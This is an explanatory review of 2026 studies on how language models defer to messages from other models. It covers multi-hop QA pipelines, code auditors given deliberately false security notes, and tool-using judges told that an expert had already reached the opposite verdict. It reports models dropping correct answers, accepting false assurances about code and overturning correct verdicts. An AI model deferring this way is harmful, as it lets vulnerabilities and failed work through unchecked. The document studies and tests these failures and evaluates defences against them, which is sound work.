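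The experiments used five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, and DROP tests reading comprehension. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that require facts from several passages. The upstream model in the main experiments was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The five downstream models were GPT-4o mini and four newer Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

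### With and without the message

The researchers varied whether the downstream model had its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or a description of the database, and whether it saw the upstream message or a blank placeholder. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o mini as the downstream model in all four conditions.

| Benchmark | Upstream answers that were wrong | Neither | Message only | Evidence only | Evidence and message |
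|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | 4.7% | 31.3% | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 33.1% | 67.4% | 72.9% | 67.2% |
| MuSiQue | 44% | 14.6% | 52.5% | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| DROP | 18% | 14.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13% | 25.7% | 72.3% | 52.4% | 74.1% |

Message value is the downstream model's accuracy with the message minus its accuracy without it. On HotpotQA, the message raises accuracy from 33.1% to 67.4% when the model has no evidence, a value of 34.3 points, and lowers it from 72.9% to 67.2% when the model has evidence, a value of −5.7 points. The difference between these values, 40 points, is the interaction between message and evidence. This interaction was positive in all 25 combinations of benchmark and downstream model, which is unsurprising because a message is more useful to a model that has no other evidence.

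The "message only" and "evidence and message" columns show how much the evidence helped once GPT-4o mini had the message. Adding it raised accuracy by 8.7 points on BIRD, by less than two points on three of the other benchmarks, and not at all on HotpotQA. Without the message, the same evidence raised accuracy by 27 to 49 points. This is partly because a good message already contains what the evidence would supply. But on HotpotQA the model did better with the evidence alone than with both, so it was not making full use of what it had.

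### Why a message should not hurt

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision for someone who uses it rationally. A reader can always plan to ignore the message and answer from the other evidence, which gives the same result as having no message, so the best plan can't be worse than that.

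Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the probability of receiving message *k*, multiplied by the expected payoff of giving answer *j* after reading it. Someone who has to answer before reading can expect a payoff of at most max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *g*(*k*, *j*). Someone who reads first can expect up to Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *g*(*k*, *j*), which is at least as large because they can pick a different answer for each message.

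The theorem concerns the average, and even a perfectly rational reader will give up some right answers. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The reader's own evidence points to the right answer on 80, the upstream model is right on 90, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 questions, and the upstream model is right on 18 of those. The reader should therefore follow it, which raises the score from 80 to 90 but replaces eight of the reader's 80 right answers with wrong ones, an override rate of 10%. If the upstream model were right on only 70 questions, the reader should ignore it, because following it would lower the score from 80 to 70.

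An override rate of about 10% is therefore not by itself a sign of bad judgement. A negative message value is a better sign, because it means the downstream model would have done better to ignore the message.

The theorem also assumes that readers will draw the right conclusion from what they learn. In Skyrms's counterexample, a prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. A more ordinary problem is a reader who trusts the source too much, and so expects the message to help when it may leave him worse off. The downstream models had no record of how often the upstream model was right, although they were told in the BIRD instructions that the draft might be wrong.

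### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Across all 25 combinations, the downstream models could answer 2,667 questions correctly from their own evidence, but switched to a wrong answer on 297 of them (11.1%) when they saw the message. A question counted as answerable alone if the model got it right in at least two of three separate runs. The highest override rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD. The next table adds up the published counts for the four benchmarks other than DROP.

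| Downstream model | Right alone | Of these, wrong with the message | Wrong alone | Of these, right with the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 361 | 43 (12%) | 269 | 74 (28%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 | 50 (13%) | 242 | 72 (30%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 (17%) | 175 | 27 (15%) |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 (11%) | 147 | 12 (8%) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 497 | 51 (10%) | 133 | 17 (13%) |
| **Total** | **2,184** | **274 (13%)** | **966** | **202 (21%)** |

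GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained more right answers than they lost. The three models that did best alone lost more than they gained, because they had fewer mistakes for the message to correct but gave up right answers about as often as the other two. GLM-5 answered 58% of the BIRD questions correctly alone, while only 39% of the upstream drafts were right, and seeing those drafts lowered its score by 12.7 points. With evidence available, the average message value over the whole study was −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3), so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

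In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger set of experiments. They gave models wrong answers that were close to the right one. Seeing such an answer raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on arithmetic problems that the models almost never solved alone, but lowered it from 100% to 41% on problems that they always solved alone.

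They also measured how much weight the models kept on their own first view. In a simplified form of their equation,

final odds = (initial odds)<sup>*w*</sup> × (effect of the message)

where the odds compare the right answer with the proposed wrong one, and *w* is 1 for a rational reader. Suppose a model starts out 9 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and a message makes the wrong one four times as likely relative to the right one. A rational reader ends at 9/4, or 2.25 to 1, and keeps the right answer. With *w* at 0.4, the initial 9 shrinks to about 2.4, the final odds are 0.6 to 1, and the model switches. Kawada and Kellis estimated *w* at between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models they tested on arithmetic. These models were therefore underrating what they already knew, as well as responding to the message.

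As with the physicians who used CORA, the overall override rate is low partly because many of the messages were right. GPT-4o mini could solve 17 of the 92 BIRD questions where the upstream draft was wrong when it worked alone, but it got 11 of those 17 wrong when it saw the draft.

### Copying the specific wrong answer

Gong and colleagues checked 82 overrides from five combinations of model and benchmark, and in 77 of them (94%) the final answer matched the upstream model's wrong answer. A message could also do harm just by confusing the downstream model or making it think again, but if each question had five plausible wrong answers, guessing among them would produce a match only about 20% of the time.

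Reconsidering the question wasn't the cause either. In a separate test on HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini reviewed each question once with the message and once with a blank in its place. Among the questions the upstream model had got wrong, GPT-4o mini answered 34 correctly only without the message and five correctly only with it.

To see whether the models were responding to the message's conclusion, the researchers had another model rewrite each message to support the opposite one. Right answers became wrong and wrong answers became right, while the format and much of the cited evidence stayed the same. The downstream model's own evidence did not change. These are the results for HotpotQA:

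| Upstream answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |

In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers tested this way, the downstream model's accuracy depended on whether the message's conclusion was right. When they changed a right conclusion to a wrong one, the model did far worse than with no message.

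The rewriting also changed the reasoning. A stricter version changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, so the answer contradicted the message's own argument. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o mini still switched to a wrong answer on 12 of 48 questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 13 of 51, but Kimi K2.6 did so on only three of 49. On BIRD, the three models together changed one answer out of 113. A conclusion can therefore mislead some models even without supporting reasoning, but supporting reasoning makes it more persuasive.

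That reasoning can be useful even when the answer is wrong. On MuSiQue, wrong messages from Kimi K2.6, the upstream model, lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 22.8 points on questions it could solve alone and raised accuracy by 19.1 points on questions it couldn't. The second group was much larger, so the wrong messages helped on average. In most cases where they helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) describes similar messages, such as one with the right equation and an arithmetic error.

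### Labels and instructions

Gong and colleagues tried several simple ways to make the downstream models more careful. They introduced the same wrong message as a teammate's draft, as the draft of "an unverified tool", or with no source. In a fourth version, they kept the teammate label but added that the evidence took precedence over the draft. The table combines results from three downstream models on HotpotQA questions that each model could answer alone.

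| What the downstream model saw | Right answers lost, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| No message | 2 |
| Draft from a teammate | 30 |
| Draft from an unverified tool | 27 |
| Draft with no source | 34 |
| Teammate's draft, with an instruction to put the evidence first | 27 |

None of the differences between the four versions with a draft was statistically significant. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, most comparisons were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than five points. Kimi K2.6 lost too few answers for a firm conclusion.

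Labels matter in some other experiments. Kawada and Kellis found that all nine models adopted a wrong number more often when it came from a tool than when a user suggested it. They also adopted it more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" the number than when the user merely believed it. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B made more errors when a wrong note came from a professor or the session's organiser than when it came from another participant. Those labels give the model a reason to trust the source, whereas Gong's labels were neutral or mildly discouraging. It may be easier to increase a model's deference with a label than to reduce it.

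The wording of the message has more effect. When Ni's notes said "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" instead of "The answer is B", errors fell by 16 points for a bare note and 27 for a note with a false argument. Such hedging is useful only if the upstream model hedges more when it is wrong.

A label can also change how a model rates an answer without changing whether the model corrects it. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer as slightly more reliable when the prompt said they had written it themselves. But they corrected every wrong answer in the comparison, regardless of the stated author. Those errors may have been too easy for a label to matter.

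### Answering first

Gong and colleagues had the downstream model answer from the evidence before showing it another model's message. On all four question-answering benchmarks, the downstream model still benefited from right messages, but answering first did not protect it from wrong ones.

Ni got a different result by putting the model's earlier reasoning and answer back into the prompt. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time, a one-sentence wrong note turned 27.6% of its right answers into wrong ones, but only 1.9% when the prompt included the earlier reasoning and answer. When a persuasive false argument replaced the note, the share fell from 40.2% to 20.5%. Including the earlier answer helped about as much when Ni attributed it to another participant, so the effect did not depend on the model recognising its own work.

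The two procedures probably differ in what the model could see. Unlike a person, who remembers answering first, a model can use its earlier answer only if the text is in its context. Gong's team recorded the first answer outside the conversation and then reused the same review prompt, so the model may not have seen its own reasoning.

Ni's method also has a serious drawback. A correct one-sentence note fixed 80.2% of the model's wrong answers when its earlier reasoning was absent, but only 23.3% when it was present. After adjusting for answers that change without any note, the drop was 40 points. The model had become less likely to change its answers, but no better at telling good notes from bad ones.

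In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found the same trade-off when they tested five ways of prompting 23 models to resist wrong answers from other models. With the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on a general knowledge test but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. An instruction the researchers wrote specifically to avoid this trade-off also produced it.

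### Step-by-step reasoning

In Gong's experiments on HotpotQA, asking models to reason step by step made almost no difference to how often three of the four followed the upstream model's own errors, even though such reasoning ought to send a model back to the evidence. For GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, the rate rose from 15% to 32%, although none of these changes was statistically significant. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 followed the wrong answer on 14 of 15 questions without step-by-step reasoning and on 10 of 18 with it, while GPT-4o mini followed it on nine of nine in both conditions.

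Reasoning worked much better against errors planted by the researchers. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 followed 45% of these errors without reasoning and 9% with it, while Kimi K2.6 followed 15% without reasoning and 1% with it. A test that used only planted errors would have made step-by-step reasoning look like a good defence. The same concern applies to the trial of warning lights for physicians, which also used planted errors.

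DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 nearly always cited relevant evidence in the reasoning that led to a wrong answer. One question was which of two directors was from the United States. The passages described Wayne Wang as "Hong Kong-born" and said that W. D. Richter was born in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then gave the same answer "for consistency". Another question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. When working alone, the model found wins in 2005 and 2010 and chose the later one. After seeing a message that gave 2005 as the answer, it quoted only the 2005 match.

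What a model writes doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, so these passages can't establish why it deferred, but they do show that it was using the evidence. In a more direct test, Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between detecting an error and avoiding it. They first asked models whether a proposed solution to a logic puzzle was valid. When the models later had to solve the puzzle with that solution in view, they adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had correctly rejected.

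Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning made models more resistant to wrong answers and more open to right ones in subjects such as mathematics, where they could work out the answer, but did neither on questions that depended on recall. Gong's downstream models, however, often followed the message even though they could work out the answer from the passages they had. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) likewise found no reliable benefit from general instructions to reason or reflect.

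### Pointing to the error

The most effective addition to the prompt was a warning that named the wrong upstream answer and the evidence it conflicted with. It significantly improved accuracy on both BIRD and MuSiQue. A general note that the message "may contain errors" helped less, and a warning about a made-up conflict did not help. The downstream models evidently used the details of the warning.

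The researchers already knew where the errors were, but a working pipeline would have to find them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models of that time could often repair a faulty argument if told which step was wrong, but were poor at finding the step. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating mistakes even with a correct solution to compare against. Today's models are better at mathematics, so these results may overstate the current difficulty.

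Gong and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the message and the evidence and judge whether the upstream answer was probably wrong. It found 61% of the wrong answers on BIRD, 43% on MuSiQue and 44% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

### When to remove a message

A pipeline with a detector could use it as a gate, by removing the messages it flags and letting the downstream model answer from the evidence. This helps when the flagged message is wrong and hurts when it is right. The gate breaks even when the share of flagged messages that are really wrong equals

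loss from removing a right message / (gain from removing a wrong one + loss from removing a right one)

On BIRD, removing a wrong message raises accuracy by 10.9 points and removing a right one lowers it by 20.7, so removal breaks even when 20.7 / (10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%, of the removed messages are wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain is 1.7 points and the loss is 25.4, so the break-even share is 25.4 / (1.7 + 25.4), or about 94%.

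Removing all the upstream drafts on BIRD lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, even though 61% of them were wrong. This happened because removing every draft is like using a detector that is right 61% of the time, which is just below BIRD's break-even point.

| | BIRD | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged messages that must be wrong to break even | 66% | 94% |
| Share that were wrong with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% (56 of 61) | 35.0% (7 of 20) |
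| Accuracy without the gate | 40.0% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with the gate | 46.0% | 73.0% |

Both changes were in the direction the sum predicts, but within the margin of error. Running the same downstream model again on the flagged BIRD questions gave 44.7% accuracy, so removing the message may account for only a small part of the improvement there. Giving those questions to a different model without the message raised accuracy to 49.3%. Differences in capability explained most of the variation in how well such replacement models did.

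This kind of gate is hard to justify when the upstream model is good. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 104 of the 120 messages were right. A detector that caught the same seven errors would be worth using only if it raised no false alarms among those 104. Even a perfect detector, which would remove all 16 wrong messages, would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

The sum also treats all wrong messages alike, though some contain useful reasoning. *SafeRoute-MAS* (2026) avoids this by estimating, for each message, the probability that removing it would fix the final answer and the probability that removing it would ruin the answer, with twice as much weight on the second. It then removes at most one message, the one with the best score, and only if that score passes a threshold. This approach still depends on a model's estimates, but they are estimates of how a message affects the final answer,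 which is what matters in a pipeline.

### Better models

In Gong's study, GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, was both the main upstream model and the main downstream one. Pairing a model with itself may encourage deference. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), downstream models that had started with a different view adopted the upstream view in 53% of cases when it came from a different model, and in 76% when it came from another copy of themselves. But the four newer downstream models in Gong's study also gave up right answers after reading GPT-4o mini's messages, and Kimi K2.6 did so more often than GPT-4o mini did.

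The five models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, and models differ widely in how readily they defer. Ni cites an experiment in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's right answers and fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A company therefore can't assume its own model's override rate is near 11%.

A more accurate upstream model does less damage because it makes fewer errors for the downstream model to copy. GPT-5.4 answered 84.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o mini. Its messages raised the downstream model's accuracy by 2.3 points, while GPT-4o mini's lowered it by 5.7 points. There were fewer overrides with GPT-5.4, but some remained because the downstream model could still follow its errors.

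The downstream models also had unusually good evidence. The researchers supplied the passages that contained the answer, or the full description of the database, so a model that followed a wrong message could have used this evidence to detect the error. In ordinary use, a search may miss the relevant passage. A downstream model would then have less reason to prefer its own answer to the message, and no way to detect an error in it.

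## A code auditor model given false analysis notes

A note about one line of code is easier to check than the messages in Gong's study, where downstream models had to work out a whole answer to tell whether a message was wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models whether C and C++ functions contained security vulnerabilities and gave them notes about particular lines, some of which were deliberately false.

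The true notes came from a conventional static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and the researchers made up the false ones. Although no language model wrote the notes, the case is relevant to handoffs between models because the auditing model has to decide whether to rely on finished statements about the code. A coding agent's summary can contain very similar statements, for example that a function validates its input. The auditing model can also read the code, so if it accepts a false note, it has failed to check something it could have checked.

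### Six sets of notes

The analyser lists each risky operation in a function, such as reading from an array or dividing. For each one, it gives the conditions that always hold when the program reaches that line, and anything the function does not guarantee. This invented function looks up a price in an array of 100 prices, numbered 0 to 99:

```c
1  int get_price(int item) {
2      if (item >= 100)
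3          return -1;
4      return prices[item];
5  }
```

If another part of the program passes −5, line 4 reads memory outside the array. Changing line 2 to `if (item < 0 || item >= 100)` fixes this.

Liu and Gao took pairs of functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset of real security fixes. Each pair contained a vulnerable function and its patched version, and a perfect auditor would flag the vulnerable one and clear the patched one. The models judged the same functions with different analysis notes and never saw the fix itself.

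| Notes | Example | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 374 |
| All true notes | Everything the analyser reports | 374 |
| Relevant true notes | "`item < 100` holds at line 4, but nothing here guarantees that `item` is at least 0" | 189 |
| Irrelevant true notes | A true warning about a line that the fix does not affect | 183 |
| False assurance, on a vulnerable function | "`item >= 0` is checked before this access (line 3)" | 83 |
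| False alarm, on a patched function | "Nothing here guarantees that `item` is at least 0" | 97 |

Line 3 contains only `return -1;`, so anyone who reads it can see that the assurance is false. The researchers made sure that a careful reader of the function could refute their false notes too.

The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the models a reason to trust the notes. But this description applied to both assurances and alarms, so it can't explain why the models would treat the two differently.

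The study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies and 16,572 audits. A configuration is a model with its reasoning mode on or off. The main comparisons use 187 of the pairs.

### Assurances did more damage than alarms

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points in the two DeepSeek configurations that received them, with a margin of error that included zero. Showing only the relevant true notes raised it by four to six points, which could also be due to chance.

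Liu and Gao measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations. The table shows the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found, with true notes and with false assurances | Patched functions cleared, with true notes and with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75%, 64% | 67%, 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning on | 87%, 90% | 37%, 55% |
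| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning on | 97%, 83% | 29%, 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88%, 87% | 31%, 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was about as large but was measured on only 29 functions. False assurances also significantly reduced detection in four of seven models tested later, by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-Max.

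False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. They significantly raised it for deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash. These models often looked at the line in question, found the check that was reported missing, and cleared the function. They did this more often than when a true note listed the check.

Some of the harm from a false assurance probably comes from losing the true warning it replaced. In the example, the true note was that `item` could be negative, which is the vulnerability. Relevant true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by about six points over no notes. That gain was within the margin of error, but it suggests that the missing warning could account for around half of the 11-point drop. The baseline already includes true notes, so the drop doesn't measure how often false notes overrode the model's own judgment.

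The seven later models all ran with reasoning off. Longer reasoning might make false assurances less harmful, since it greatly reduced the influence of the errors that Gong's team planted.

### Measuring which way verdicts move

Accuracy can hide deference because some models flag most functions as vulnerable. With true notes, qwen-plus flagged 77% of all functions, which left little room for false alarms in the notes to raise that rate.

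Other tests of this kind have the same problem. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, which judged both functions correctly in only 7% to 18% of PrimeVul pairs. Across six sets of pairs, the models' F1 scores closely followed how often they flagged both functions and were almost unrelated to how often they got both right. These low scores don't mean that models can't find vulnerabilities in real software. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection which found that many functions in such datasets are vulnerable only because of the code that calls them, which the models did not see.

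Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in the direction it pointed:

assurance shift = share of vulnerable functions called safe with false assurances − share called safe with true notes

alarm shift = share of patched functions called vulnerable with false alarms − share called vulnerable with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose a model calls 20 of 100 vulnerable functions safe when the notes are true and 31 when they contain false assurances, an assurance shift of +0.11. Suppose it also calls 40 of 100 patched functions vulnerable with true notes and 34 with false alarms. The alarm shift is then −0.06, and the asymmetry is 0.17. If the notes only made the model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry would be near zero.

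The shifts in this example are averages across the seven later models. Their mean asymmetry, calculated from unrounded values, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for every one except Kimi K2.6, which flagged most functions regardless of the notes. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before running the other seven, though no outside party recorded the date.

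The measure doesn't fully correct for a model's leaning. A model that flags most functions has more room to move towards "safe" than towards "vulnerable". But limited room can only bring the alarm shift close to zero, not below it, and the average shift was negative.

Bare labels have a different effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", with no details. When the label changed from safe to vulnerable, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for vulnerable functions rose by 28 points, but the rate at which it wrongly flagged harmless ones rose by 32 points. GPT-5.2's rates fell by nine and 11 points, respectively. The label changed how readily both models flagged code but did not make them better at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones. Unlike a note about a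 missing check on `item`, a bare label gives a model no specific claim to verify.

The direction of the asymmetry also depends on the task. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in judge models. On four of five datasets, notes that falsely marked work as failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes that falsely marked it as passed.

### Why a model checks an alarm

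Liu and Gao suggest that a model looks for the missing check after an alarm, but has a reason to stop examining the line after an assurance. The models' written answers fit this explanation. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, and Kimi K3 disputed 61% and 24%, respectively. The exception among the first four configurations was qwen-plus, which disputed 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms. When it disputed an assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases.

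A simpler explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, because a model has to establish that the code contains no check rather than find a single one. The researchers tested this by asking deepseek-chat, in a separate call, to compare each note with the code.

| Type of note | Number | Share the model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 251 | 76% |
| True assurance | 203 | 2% |
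| False alarm | 428 | 79% |
| True warning | 488 | 45% |

When asked, the model rejected false assurances almost as often as false alarms, so it could usually have caught the false assurances during the audit. Difficulty still played some part, since among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model rejected every false assurance for 36 functions and every false alarm for 48.

An earlier trial with 30 pairs also supports the idea that notes can end a search too soon. Without notes, deepseek-chat judged ten pairs correctly. Given the analyser's notes as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. People make similar errors of omission when automation gives no warning.

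Another result fits less well with the idea that false assurances stopped deepseek-chat from looking. When Liu and Gao deleted all the assurances from the notes, the model did no better on the functions that had carried false ones. But this also deleted true assurances, and deleting assurances from entirely true notes reduced detection by ten points, so a gain and a loss may have cancelled out. The model may also treat an operation listed without a warning as safe.

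Liu and Gao also mention two other possible causes, which their experiments can't rule out. Training that makes models agreeable may make them more likely to accept statements that leave them less to do, and a prompt about security may make alarms more prominent.

### The wording that failed to replicate

The researchers first tried to reduce deference by changing how the notes appeared in the audit prompt. One version printed the text of any line that a note cited, so in the example the auditor would see `return -1;` right next to the statement that line 3 checks `item`. This made no difference. Telling deepseek-chat to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised detection under false assurances by 11 points, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of versions tried.

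The best version rewrote each assurance as a claim to verify, so "holds here" became "to verify: the tool reports". Detection rose from 64% to 82%, as the auditor found 16 vulnerable functions it had missed before and missed one it had found. This looked like an easy and very effective remedy.

Liu and Gao then tried the same wording on functions from 192 new pairs. Detection rose from 38% to 45%, with ten functions gained and five lost, which could easily be chance. They had chosen this wording as the best of four versions using the same 83 functions on which they measured its benefit, and the best of several versions usually owes part of its lead to luck. False assurances also did slightly less harm on the new pairs, which left less to recover. A company that tries several prompts on a small test set and keeps the best one should expect a smaller benefit than it measured, unless it tests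 that prompt again on new material.

### Checking each note in a separate call

After that failure, the researchers developed further remedies on a separate set of 237 pairs. The most successful remedy used two calls. In the first, the model compared every note with the code, marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quoted the deciding line. In the second, it audited the function using the remaining notes and a list of the refuted ones.

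This raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 59% to 72%. Removing the refuted notes without mentioning them gained only six points. The difference makes sense if part of the problem is that the auditor lacks the true note's warning. An auditor who is told that the code contradicts "`item >= 0` is checked" learns that `item` may be negative, which the true note would have revealed. Removing the false note doesn't give the auditor that information.

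Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes raised its score by five points when the notes gave false assurances. This was the only method under which true notes measurably helped, also by five points. Combining it with separate checking gave no extra protection.

Liu and Gao then fixed the two-call method and tested it once on 300 new pairs.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found despite false assurances, before and after | Effect when the notes were true |
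|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54%, 66% | No change in accuracy |
| qwen-plus | 78%, 84% | Detection of vulnerable functions fell by 5 points (not significant) |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the six-point gain for qwen-plus was not. The deepseek-chat result may also overstate how well separate checking works. On these pairs, false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's score by only about six points compared with true notes, so separate checking more than reversed the drop. This is probably because each false assurance was about the operation that made the function vulnerable, and a list of refuted assurances therefore pointed to the vulnerability. An analyser's ordinary mistakes will often be about harmless lines, and a list of those would help less.

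The value of the method also depends on how often assurances are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 vulnerable functions come with false assurances. At the rates in the table, deepseek-chat would find six more vulnerabilities with separate checking, but would need twice as many model calls. Qwen-plus would find three more among those 50, but if the five-point fall with true notes is real, it would miss about 48 more among the other 950. A company considering the method should test it as carefully on correct notes as on false ones.

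Research on coding agents also favours separate checking over instructions. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of checking agents' work, using seven models and two coding benchmarks. Adding an instruction to verify the work changed the average success rate by −1.1 to +3.9 points, depending on the benchmark and where the instruction appeared. Review by a second model, which started afresh and could run its own tests, raised the rate by 3.9 to 9.5 points and increased costs by at most 25%. These reviewers checked an agent's finished work, not notes it had received, and they could run the program, whereas Liu and Gao's models could only read code.

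### Dismissing true alarms

A model that tends to reject warnings does well when all of them are false, but in the separate checking test deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the true ones. This matters because developers increasingly use models to filter out the many false warnings that static analysers produce. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the best agent tested identified up to 93.3% of the false warnings in a set of real Java projects, but that aggressive filtering can also discard warnings about real vulnerabilities.

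*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for filtering warnings on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40, depending on the method.

One of the bugs they studied resembles the price example but is much harder to see. The code rejected any value above 16, then used the value to limit a loop over a 16-element array. A large negative number could pass this check and become 17 when the program stored it in a smaller integer type. Both a model-based filter and a human reviewer had dismissed the warning. A false assurance that arises in practice may well be like this, based on a real check that is in the right place but doesn't work. Liu and Gao's fabricated assurances were easier to refute, so their results may understate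 how often models would accept one that arises in practice.

Li and colleagues have the model write a small program that sets up the suspicious code for analysis. A conventional analyser, rather than the model, then determines whether the error can occur there. With GPT-5.5, this removed 64% of the false alarms and none of the 40 confirmed bugs. Letting the model decide gave overall accuracy 2.0 to 5.5 points higher because it removed more false alarms, but it also removed more than a quarter of the real bugs, which makes it the worse choice for security work.

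Commercial tools also focus on checking alarms. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a scanner that re-examines each finding "to prove or disprove it" before a developer sees it. This spares developers false alarms, but when the scanner wrongly classifies code as safe, there is no finding to re-examine.

Liu and Gao recommend that pipelines give priority to checking an analyser's assurances. Their results support this, since deepseek-chat was much better at telling true assurances from false ones (it rejected 2% of the true ones and 76% of the false ones) than true warnings from false ones (45% and 79%). A pipeline could use a model to check only the assurances and leave the warnings to a conventional analyser or a person, although Liu and Gao did not test this.

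## A judge model told that the work has already been reviewed

The code auditors in Liu and Gao's study could only read code. A judge model with tools can also run it, query the database an agent was asked to change, or open a web page the agent cited. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that bases its verdict on explicit checks and their results. One might expect it to disregard a false statement about the work, since it can inspect the work itself.

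In November 2026, Brown and colleagues tested this by telling the judge, in one sentence added to its instructions, that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and reached a confident verdict. The stated verdict was always the opposite of the judge's own. In an ordinary pipeline, a similar note might come from a cheap screening model or from a person who glanced at the run.

### Judging the same work twice

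The judge received the full record of an agent's steps and tools for inspecting the result. It assessed each item three times without the note and three times with it, and the researchers used the majority verdict from each set of three. Automatic checks independent of the judge had established whether the agent had succeeded.

Three of the five datasets came from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judge models that can use tools. They cover database tasks, file management and web research. The other two were Terminal-Bench 2.0, which contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents fix reported bugs in real software. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

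The table shows each judge's override rate, here the share of its correct verdicts that the note turned wrong.

| Dataset | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File management | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
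| **Average of the five** | **40%** | **17%** | **38%** | **27%** |

Some of these figures rest on few items. Qwen's 77%, for example, is 36 of 47. Every note in this comparison was wrong, so its rates are naturally higher than the 11% in Gong's study, where many messages were right. A closer comparison is the 35% of right answers that physicians gave up when CORA was wrong.

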